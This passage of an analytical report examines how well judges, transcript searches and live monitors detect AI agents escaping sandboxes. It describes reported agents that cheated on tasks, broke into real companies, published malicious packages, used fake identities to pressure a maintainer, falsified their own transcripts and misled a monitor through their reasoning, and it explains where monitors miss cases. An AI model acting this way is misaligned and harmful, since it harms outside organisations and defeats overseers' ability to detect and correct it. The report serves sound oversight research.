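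The main result probably holds despite these problems. The models tried to cheat in 33.0% of tasks when given no warning and in 8.5% when given the most severe one. Missed cases alone could explain this drop only if the labelling procedure were almost four times as sensitive without a warning as with the most severe one. Smaller changes are less certain. For example, the number of tasks in which the models searched the sandbox rose from 15 to 20, which a few labelling errors could explain.

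The total also depended on what counted as cheating. An earlier audit of Cybench found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues found it in 37.1% of successful runs without a warning. They attribute part of the difference to their broader categories. For example, they counted a web search as cheating if it named the challenge or the competition, even if the agent never found a solution. Human reviewers could agree perfectly with each other under either definition, but the two definitions could still produce very different rates.

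Neither kind of cheating is necessarily an escape attempt. The agents had permission to use a web search tool, so searching for solutions violated the spirit of the exercise, and its stated rules if there was a warning, but did not take them outside the sandbox. Looking for the evaluator's files is closer to an escape attempt, but it often happens inside the sandbox too.

### From R-Judge to its successors

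Some researchers have built public collections of labelled transcripts for testing judges. The first for agent safety was *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), which contains 569 records averaging 2.6 turns each. People labelled each record safe or unsafe and reached a consensus. GPT-4o did best of the 11 models tested.

Kouremetis and colleagues cite that result as an accuracy of 74.42%, but the original figure is an F1 of 74.45%. GPT-4o caught 85% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 48% of the safe ones, so its accuracy was about 69%. Because 52.7% of the records were unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would get an F1 of 69%, only about five points below GPT-4o's.

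When Yuan and colleagues added a list of risk types to the prompt, GPT-4o's sensitivity rose to 90%, but the model wrongly flagged 70% of the safe records. Giving an escape judge a long list of possible escape routes might have a similar effect, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai et al., 2025) reports an accuracy of 96.1% on the same collection. Its method gives the judge worked examples of similar cases with the correct labels. These examples come from the collection under test and make up roughly a tenth of it. The result suggests that labelled examples from an evaluator's own tasks could help a great deal. It is much weaker evidence about a new sandbox or a new kind of agent, for which no such examples exist yet.

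A harder successor suggests that the general problem is still unsolved. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, generated 1,000 longer transcripts with simulated tools, of which 497 are unsafe. GPT-5.4 had the best F1, at 76.7%. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly lower, at 74.9%, but made a different trade-off:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision on *ATBench* | False-positive rate | Precision if 1 in 1,000 were unsafe |
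|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 68.5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 79.3% | 18% | 0.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. Neither model would be usable for a rare behaviour, but Gemini 3 Flash would produce fewer than half as many false flags as the other, and the F1 ranking does not show this difference.

Five reviewers checked all of the *ATBench* labels, changing only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts and leaving 995 unchanged. This may overstate how often they would have chosen the same labels independently. The procedure that generated each transcript had already given it an intended label, and the reviewers may have accepted some labels that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. They made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, which suggests that sorting unsafe behaviour into categories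 is harder than recognising it.

Most public collections have a similar balance of cases. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists six, which together contain 9,487 transcripts. About 42% of these are unsafe, and the lowest share in any one collection is 18%. "Unsafe" covers far more than escape attempts. In *R-Judge*, it includes an agent that turns off the security cameras when a user asks it to switch off the electrical devices at home. A judge could do well on such cases and still fail to tell a blocked package download from an attempt to leave a sandbox.

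### When the human label is wrong

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct, but human labels are sometimes wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated monitors had flagged training environments (the tasks on which it trains models by trial and error) that were broken or that a model could cheat. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

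Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, and the flags concerned the design of tasks, not an agent's behaviour. The case still matters for escape detectors because developers usually measure a detector's precision by reviewing its flags. Each wrongly dismissed flag makes the detector look less precise than it is, and if the developer then adjusts it to match the reviewers, it will miss the same cases. Workload may have contributed to the mistakes, since Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them and a person had to decide on every flag. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

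When attempts are rare, a few errors in the human labels can noticeably distort a judge's scores. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain an attempt and a judge labels all 1,000 correctly. A human reader finds 16 of the attempts and mistakenly labels five harmless transcripts as attempts. Measured against this reader, the perfect judge has a sensitivity of 76%, a precision of 80% and a kappa of 0.78, so an evaluator who saw only these figures might waste time trying to improve it.

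In other cases, there may be no single correct label. The collection that Luo and colleagues built for *AgentAuditor* has two human labels for each of 1,476 records, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), about 10% of the items are ambiguous. Even a much smaller share of ambiguous items could make up most of a count of escape attempts. If 0.1% of runs contained a clear attempt and another 1% were borderline, the rate based on human labels would be 0.1% under a lenient standard and 1.1% under a strict one. A judge might match either standard well, so the evaluator has to state which one the labellers used.

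Evaluators can also test the labellers by mixing in runs whose outcome is already known, such as ones in which an agent retrieved a planted secret, and counting how many the labellers recognise. A second reviewer with access to the telemetry could recheck a random sample of dismissed flags. Both checks take time away from labelling new runs, but without them an evaluator can't tell whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or the human's.

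## Searches of stored transcripts after real incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own stored transcripts for similar cases. Nobody knows how many incidents an archive of this kind contains, so researchers can't directly measure what share of them a search has found, as they could with a human-labelled validation set.

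### The July review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six runs. In each run, the agent had to find a hidden flag on a machine in a fictional setting. The prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration in environments built by Irregular, an outside company that makes such tests.

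- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain shared the fictional target's name. It did this in four separate runs, which took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so it was online. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
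- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence of them had been in storage for about three months and might have gone unnoticed without the search.

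The review found unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It would not have counted an agent that tried to get online and failed, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often Claude tries to leave a sandbox. The review also missed a case.

### The batch that the search missed

In a September assessment, Anthropic said it had relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In this kind of search, an AI agent typically decides where to look and what to look for next, instead of applying one fixed test to every record. This is fast, but transcripts the agent never opens get no label. Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models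 and had agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

A fourth missed incident dates from January 2026. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried eight times to quit, but another misconfiguration prevented it. The model then found a third party's machine, broke in with a password it had discovered, changed the system's settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found the transcript about seven months later.

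This seems to have been a failure of coverage rather than judgement, because the search never properly examined the transcript. Tests of detectors normally don't measure coverage, because they measure sensitivity only on runs that the detector reads. If a search covers 75% of the incidents in an archive, even a perfect judge will find only 75% of them. An evaluator can check coverage without reading any transcripts, by listing every batch and using network settings or logs to see which ones could reach the internet.

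The January transcript might also have been hard to label correctly. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model considered that its target might be an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning, and those blocks were clustered around one point in the run. A search for passages where an agent doubts its target would have found very few matches. A judge that reads a long transcript in segments might see no such doubt in most of them.

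Anthropic also changed its reading of the incidents it had found in July. It first described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs. A judge that reads the reasoning could make the same mistake, as one of Anthropic's monitors later did in a replay of the Mythos 5 run.

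Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from that run one at a time, without what came before. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to treat these outputs as signs of a real system. This suggests adding a pass to archive searches that reads tool outputs without the agent's commentary. The result comes from a single incident, though, and doesn't show how many extra false alarms such a pass would raise.

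### From 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that published the July review), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs of agents that other agents had started. Having Claude read them all would have been expensive, so Anthropic split the search into two stages. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

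The first stage passed 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. This is a small share, but it leaves a large number of harmless transcripts for the judge to mislabel. Anthropic's summary of the search doesn't give Claude's false-positive rate in the second stage. The following table works out the consequences of several possible rates, assuming that Claude also flags all seven of the runs involved in the known incidents:

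| False-positive rate in the second stage | False alarms | Share of flagged runs that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 92,000 | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 920 | 0.8% |
| 0.001% | 92 | 7% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be very good for a judge, but people would still need more than 1,500 hours to review the 9,200 false alarms at ten minutes each. Ten minutes may be too short, since the agent was active for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each of the seven known runs. People or a further automated step must dismiss nearly all the flags, and they can also dismiss a real incident by mistake.

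The first stage still reduces the workload enormously. If Claude had reviewed all 481 million transcripts with the same 0.1% rate, it would have raised 481,000 false alarms. The price is that any incident missed by the first stage never reaches Claude. With coverage $c$ (the share of incidents that are in the searched archive), first-stage sensitivity $s_1$, and second-stage sensitivity $s_{2|1}$ on the incidents that passed the first stage, the share of incidents found is

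$$s = c \times s_1 \times s_{2|1}.$$

If the two stages miss incidents independently, $s_{2|1}$ equals the sensitivity Claude would have on all incidents. Suppose 90% of incidents are in the archive, the first stage passes 95% of those, and Claude recognises 90% of the ones it reads. The search then finds about 77% of incidents, even though each step keeps at least 90%.

Assuming that the stages' misses are independent may be too pessimistic. Suppose two stages would each miss 10% of incidents if they read the whole archive. If their misses are independent, the search finds 81% of incidents. If both stages miss exactly the same incidents, it finds 90%, because the second stage loses nothing further. Some overlap is likely here, because both stages read the same transcripts and so lack the same information.

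Random sampling of the unflagged transcripts is slow even in a small archive and impractical in one this large. If ten of the 471.8 million transcripts that the first stage left unflagged contained a serious incident, reviewers would have to read around 122 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

### How much a clean result is worth

The search did find all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But four is a small test. A search with a sensitivity of only 47% would find four out of four about 5% of the time by luck, because

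$$0.47^4 \approx 0.05.$$

The 95% lower bound on sensitivity is therefore about 47%. Counting runs instead of incidents gives seven out of seven and raises the bound to about 65%. This is too high because four of those runs attacked the same company in the same evaluation, so a search that found one would probably find the others.

Even the 47% bound holds only if the four incidents are a fair sample of everything the search was meant to find. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search. If it adjusted the scan or Claude's instructions until they flagged these incidents, the bound no longer holds, because finding them again mainly shows that the adjustment worked. The known incidents may also be unusually easy to find. They all happened in security exercises from one supplier, and three of them had already turned up in a hurried search. A better test would hide other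 runs with known outcomes in the archive, such as some from the Siren evaluation, without telling the search's designers what they look like. Finding 59 out of 59 would support a lower bound of 95% for incidents of that type.

The clean result makes it unlikely that the archive contains many more incidents like the four. If there were 20 more and each had a 47% chance of being found, a search would miss all of them about three times in a million. If there were four more, it would miss them all about 8% of the time, so the archive could still contain a few. At a sensitivity of 90%, the chance of missing both of two further incidents would be 1%. These figures hold only if any undiscovered incidents are about as visible as the known ones.

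They also apply only to what Anthropic was looking for. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, so it could miss an agent that broke out of its container onto the host machine and contacted nothing public. The reported result is also limited by severity. A failed attempt to get past a network filter is an escape attempt under most definitions, but it is less severe than breaking into a company, so the archive could contain thousands of such attempts without contradicting Anthropic's statement. The narrower search that Anthropic described on 31 August, which counted only exploited flaws in the sandbox, doesn't cover these cases either.

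METR's investigation may provide a partial check. Its agreement with Anthropic, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it.

### A false tip, found after 72 days

A later discovery shows how much the results of a search depend on what people search for. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) covers a report that Anthropic released on 9 October. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police later found the submission in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

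The police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* says Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October. The discovery came 72 days after the action, and the notification nine days later. The 72 days don't measure a detector's speed, because they include any time in which nobody was looking for this kind of behaviour.

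Anthropic found the tip after publishing the result of its search of 481 million transcripts, but the tip does not contradict that result. The transcript may have been outside the archive, or Claude may have missed it or flagged it as something less severe than a break-in. A scan for web addresses could not have singled it out, because every run in this test involved visiting websites.

A search for broken instructions might also have missed the false tip. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. To find the tip, a judge would need a different question, such as whether the agent sent false information to a real person or organisation.

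The agent had permission to use the web, so the false tip was not an attempt to leave a sandbox. Other cases in the October report are closer to an escape attempt. Anderson reports that Anthropic classes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A search for persistence would catch many escape attempts, but also workarounds that stay inside the sandbox.

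### AISI's review of 122 runs

AISI's search began with a telemetry alert on 28 July 2026, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed the whole evaluation using automated transcript scanning and manual analysis by experts. According to the security company NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the material comprised 122 runs and more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run.

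The reviewers found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its code. A person caught the malicious code and refused it. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the evaluation could have caught it sooner.

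AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape from the sandbox. Anthropic's first-stage filter would also have helped little, because a public address in the transcript could come from an agent downloading a tool it was allowed to use. The reviewers had to check each action against the scope of the task, which is feasible for 122 runs but not for millions.

Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's figures imply that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) contained at least one such action. The runs were not independent trials, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One run could therefore increase the number of actions in several others.

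The test conditions also affected the count. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the permitted scope, although agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were also switched off. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks unsurprising given open internet access and no filters, whereas AISI had not expected such severe behaviour. Both agree that the set-up enabled the attacks, which is a good reason not to apply the 21% figure to other settings.

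AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for comparable behaviour. This search is harder than the one it has finished, because reviewers have no network alert to help them choose which runs to open first.

### Counting participants in the Hugging Face attack

The agents behind the Hugging Face attack almost certainly escaped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Investigators found it harder to establish how many agents had taken part.

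For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security exercises, and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some, usually those whose tasks were impossible by mistake, discovered that they could exchange messages through a shared internal store of software packages. METR had a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from this improvised message board, as well as about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning.

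METR concluded from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and that about 700 of them had gone on to join the attack. That is 58% of the agents on the board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, the 700 would be 3.5% of it, and a higher total would make the share smaller. METR's analysis includes only agents that used the board, so it doesn't establish how many of the others tried to get out on their own.

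The board let METR connect agents to one another more easily than a collection of separate transcripts would have, but its messages used names the agents had chosen for themselves. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a joint project. It learned only on its third visit that PHASEONE was an agent's name, and that the name usually referred to a later agent that had adopted a version of an earlier agent's name. Because of mistakes like this, investigators can treat two agents as one or miss an agent altogether.

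METR also used an automated classifier to sort the messages into categories. The classifier was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the benchmark's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They add that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data and that agents also used other, less important boards. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore approximate, but the errors would have to be very large to change the finding that hundreds of agents took part.

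A more troubling problem is that some transcripts contained false entries. The agents researched ways to alter their own records because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another in places. All the cases METR saw were small in scale, but the 7% excludes any falsification that the investigators failed to recognise. A judge or command rule that reads only the transcript would accept the false entries, so an evaluator needs a record that the agent cannot edit.

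Hugging Face had such a record of the activity on its own side. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company's reconstruction contains 17,613 actions grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The first recovered action dates from 9 July, while METR places the start of the attack on 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face later corrected the duration it had given for the incident to about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half inside its own infrastructure. The number of agents cannot be worked out from the action or cluster counts, and dividing the actions among METR's 700 agents would not give a valid average because the two records cover different activity.

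## Replays of known incidents and live monitoring

After an incident, a developer can replay the stored record through a new detector to see whether it would have raised an alarm, and how early. The detector receives the transcript step by step, with only the information it would have had at each point. The developer already knows that the run contains an incident, so nobody has to label it.

Replays test sensitivity on very few cases. At 95% confidence, a detector that catches all three of three incidents could still have a sensitivity as low as 37%, and one that catches two could have one as low as 14%.

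The developer also has to replay ordinary runs of the same kind to measure false positives. Anthropic has many of these, since nearly all of the 141,006 evaluation runs in its July review contained no break-in. If a detector flagged none of 10,000 such runs, its false-positive rate would be below about 0.03%.

### Anthropic's replays

In its September assessment, Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It tested four kinds of detector, none of which had been running during the original evaluations.

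Anthropic built a live monitor in August. According to Anthropic's account of its new safeguards, when the monitor flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live monitors catch the behaviour in the incidents "reliably", but gives no percentage. It built the monitors in response to these incidents, so the result mainly confirms that they work as designed.

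For the other detectors, the results were:

| Detector | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model described the harm |

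These percentages don't measure sensitivity, because a run that ends in a break-in also contains many harmless steps that an ideal detector would not flag.

The cyber classifiers are filters that stop customers from using Claude for attacks. Anthropic tested the versions it uses with Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and all of them would have blocked all three incidents. They triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens and before the agent had done much, if anything. Anthropic thinks this was because the instructions described an offensive security exercise. It then scored the agents' actions without the instructions, which produced the figure of over 40%. Many of the flagged turns, however, came before the agent had reached the public internet.

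The classifiers therefore detected hacking, which was the assigned task, and would probably also have stopped a run that stayed within its limits. That is reasonable for a product that shouldn't help with attacks. In a security evaluation, however, a classifier like this could detect escape attempts with 100% sensitivity and still have a false-positive rate close to 100%. Anthropic doesn't use the cyber classifiers or auto mode in its cyber evaluations because they flag too much.

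### What happens after a block

When auto mode denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the user sees a dialog asking whether to approve the action.

If denials are independent, the chance that three successive actions are all denied is about 29% at a block rate of 66% and 0.03% at a rate of 7%. Real denials probably come in clusters, but the difference helps explain why Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but doubts that it would have reliably prevented harm by the internal model. All three block rates are well below the 96% to 100% from the Siren replay, which counted only the first command aimed at the bait.

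To find out what the agents might have done after a block, Anthropic used resampling, restarting the models from a chosen point in the transcript with the denial added. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to reconnaissance. The internal model rarely tried to continue. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and ran into further blocks. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests and didn't establish how often Mythos 5 would eventually succeed.

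Anthropic suggests that auto mode blocked so little of the internal model's run because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, and auto mode is instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises. OpenAI similarly wrote in its August report on the Hugging Face incident that expected and unauthorised actions are hard to tell apart in cyber evaluations.

A detector can more easily tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones if it knows which systems the agent is allowed to attack. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems were in scope, so a detector could not have learned this even from the full prompt. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to put the scope in every prompt and give it to the monitor. It also wants the limits worded as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which can turn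 out to be false.

### The monitor that believed the agent

The offline monitor reads transcripts after the fact. Its first stage is Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, and a second stage filters the flags it raises. Anthropic designed the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also relies on it to detect unusually reckless actions such as those in the incidents.

The monitor would probably have missed the most serious case. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions, up from about 1%.

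Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on the internal model's run. The monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls and results alone, perhaps because they don't clearly show that the agent had harmed anybody. With the reasoning included, the monitor caught the incident because the model had described the harm there.

That success may have been lucky. When Anthropic restarted the internal model from the point where it had originally backed away, the model backed away again only about 5.5% of the time. The monitor might still have caught some of the other 94.5%, because a model can describe harm and carry on regardless. But a monitor that depends on an agent having second thoughts will do badly when the agent doesn't have them.

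The monitor missed at least one of the three incidents whether or not it saw the reasoning. A developer could run it both ways and flag a transcript if either version does. In this replay, that would have caught all three incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms. Anthropic plans to make the monitor harder to sway. Meanwhile, it runs an additional classifier on its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

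The comparison also depends on what counts as catching an incident. The offline monitor flagged 1% of actions, which Anthropic treats as a miss, but one flagged turn is enough for the cyber classifiers to end a session. If one flag from the offline monitor had been enough to make someone open the transcript, flagging 1% of a long run might have been enough to catch the incident.

Three incidents are too few to choose between such designs, but detectors could also be tested on simulated tasks that Anthropic has built. The tasks cover ordinary software, data and infrastructure work, and an agent can't complete them without probing or breaking a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 made a concrete attempt to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The runs could provide hundreds of attempts for testing, along with cases in which the agent stayed inside the sandbox.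 But the attempts may be easier to recognise than real ones, because an automated auditor sets up the situations to provoke them.

### OpenAI's layers

A developer that wants to intervene during a run needs a detector quick and cheap enough to use on everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) presents a system that divides detection among four layers. The fullest description in the press is NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

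Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. In layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent in layer 2 reconstructs the events and can read the agent's earlier transcripts and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work such as training and evaluations, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison is particularly useful because agents can falsify parts of their own transcripts, as some did in the Hugging Face attack.

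In layer 2, a security investigator looks for cases that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, and an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. This barely improves detection. If the probes alone caught 90% of cases, the sample would raise the share reaching layer 1 to 90.5%. The sample is useful for estimating how many cases the probes miss, since each case found in it represents about 20 in the unflagged activity. Even if no cases were found in the sample, the probes could still have missed up to 58, at 95% confidence. The estimate also excludes any cases that the later layers fail to recognise.

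OpenAI sends its most sensitive traffic straight to layer 1, bypassing the probes. This traffic comes from its frontier training runs and its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks are 30 minutes apart and an escape is equally likely at any moment between them, the next check comes 15 minutes after the escape on average.

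The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This fills a serious gap, because OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running in the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*.

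NDTV Profit's account gives no false-positive rate for any layer. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much its monitoring missed in open-ended real traffic. OpenAI's newer post says its tests of the monitors include simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). These are better suited to finding misses than a replay of one famous incident.

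### An alert 30 minutes after the escape

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have intervened before the models reached external services. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation.

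An incident with many agents is also a relatively easy test. The system needs to recognise only one of them to raise the alarm. If it had just a 5% chance of flagging each agent, and 100 agents were misbehaving, it would flag at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%,$$

assuming independent chances. Fewer agents may have been active in the first half hour, and their behaviour was certainly not independent. Even so, an early alert about a large group is weak evidence that the system would notice a single agent acting alone.

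A live case from 20 September is better evidence on that point. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox. It got there through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. Business Today attributes the opening to a misconfiguration. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

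Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours and then revised its procedures for intervening. Most of the delay came after the detector had flagged the run. A similar delay in July would still have left more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but an agent that needs only minutes to do damage would have finished by then. OpenAI's system can now pause some workloads automatically after a critical alert.

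After the September alarm, OpenAI's analysis found other agents that had reached external services through DNS, and the monitors had not flagged all of them at the expected severity. In some cases, the person or system interpreting the alert concluded that the agent hadn't got out because it failed to get the information it was seeking, even though its requests had reached services outside the sandbox. Mediafax doesn't say how many cases there were, so they can't be used to calculate the monitors' sensitivity.

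This mistake matters for any detector that distinguishes attempts from escapes. If an agent reaches an outside server but receives a useless answer, its transcript may look much like that of an agent whose request never left. A network log can distinguish the two cases if it records whether the request got through. OpenAI has since limited DNS requests to a short list of domains and added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent this kind of access on its own.

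### False alarms in ordinary work

Few companies publish the results of human reviews of a detector's flags. Snowflake, a cloud data company, did so for a detector that reads agents' sessions on its internal systems. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, checking the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome. They confirmed 21 detections (3.4%) and classed 561 sessions (92%) as authorised engineering or security work. Two more were candidate detections, and 26 needed further context. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions turned out to be real detections, the detector's precision would be only 8%.

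Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, including defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Sandboxed agents do many of the same things. Snowflake found that neither an agent's technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing whether somebody had authorised the work.

The detector mainly targeted misuse by people who direct an agent towards a harmful goal, and Snowflake says it is not a general detector of misaligned agents. The confirmed cases included agents that went beyond the apparent scope of a request and attempts that other controls had blocked. But Snowflake doesn't say how many of the 21 confirmed cases were of either kind, so the 3.4% can't be used to estimate precision for escape attempts.

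The review doesn't give a false-positive rate, which would require the number of sessions the detector read, or a sensitivity, which would require searching the unflagged sessions for misses. Snowflake doesn't present the results as accuracy in production. It keeps model errors and unreadable answers visible as failures instead of recording them as harmless, so that a broken detector isn't mistaken for a week with few incidents.

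### Stopping a run and counting attempts

If Snowflake's detector had automatically ended every session it flagged, it would have interrupted about 27 authorised sessions for each confirmed detection. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed case would do. Let $c$ be the cost of stopping a clean run and $L$ the cost of letting a real attempt continue. If the probability that a flagged run contains a real attempt is $p$, stopping it is worthwhile when

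$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}.$$

With $p$ at 3.4%, this means a missed case must be at least 28 times as harmful as an interrupted session. That is easily true of a stolen customer database, but probably not of a blocked package download.

A detector that counts attempts has no such costs to balance. It needs its errors to be small compared with the number of real attempts, or at least well enough known to correct for them. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 runs contain a real attempt, and an evaluator can set the same detector to either of two thresholds:

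| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.05% |
| Real attempts flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Clean runs flagged | 1,998 | 50 |
| Apparent attempt rate | 2.09% | 0.11% |

The low threshold catches 35 more attempts but also stops 1,948 more clean runs, or about 56 for each extra attempt caught. That may be worthwhile if an escape could do serious damage, but the apparent rate of attempts is almost 21 times too high.

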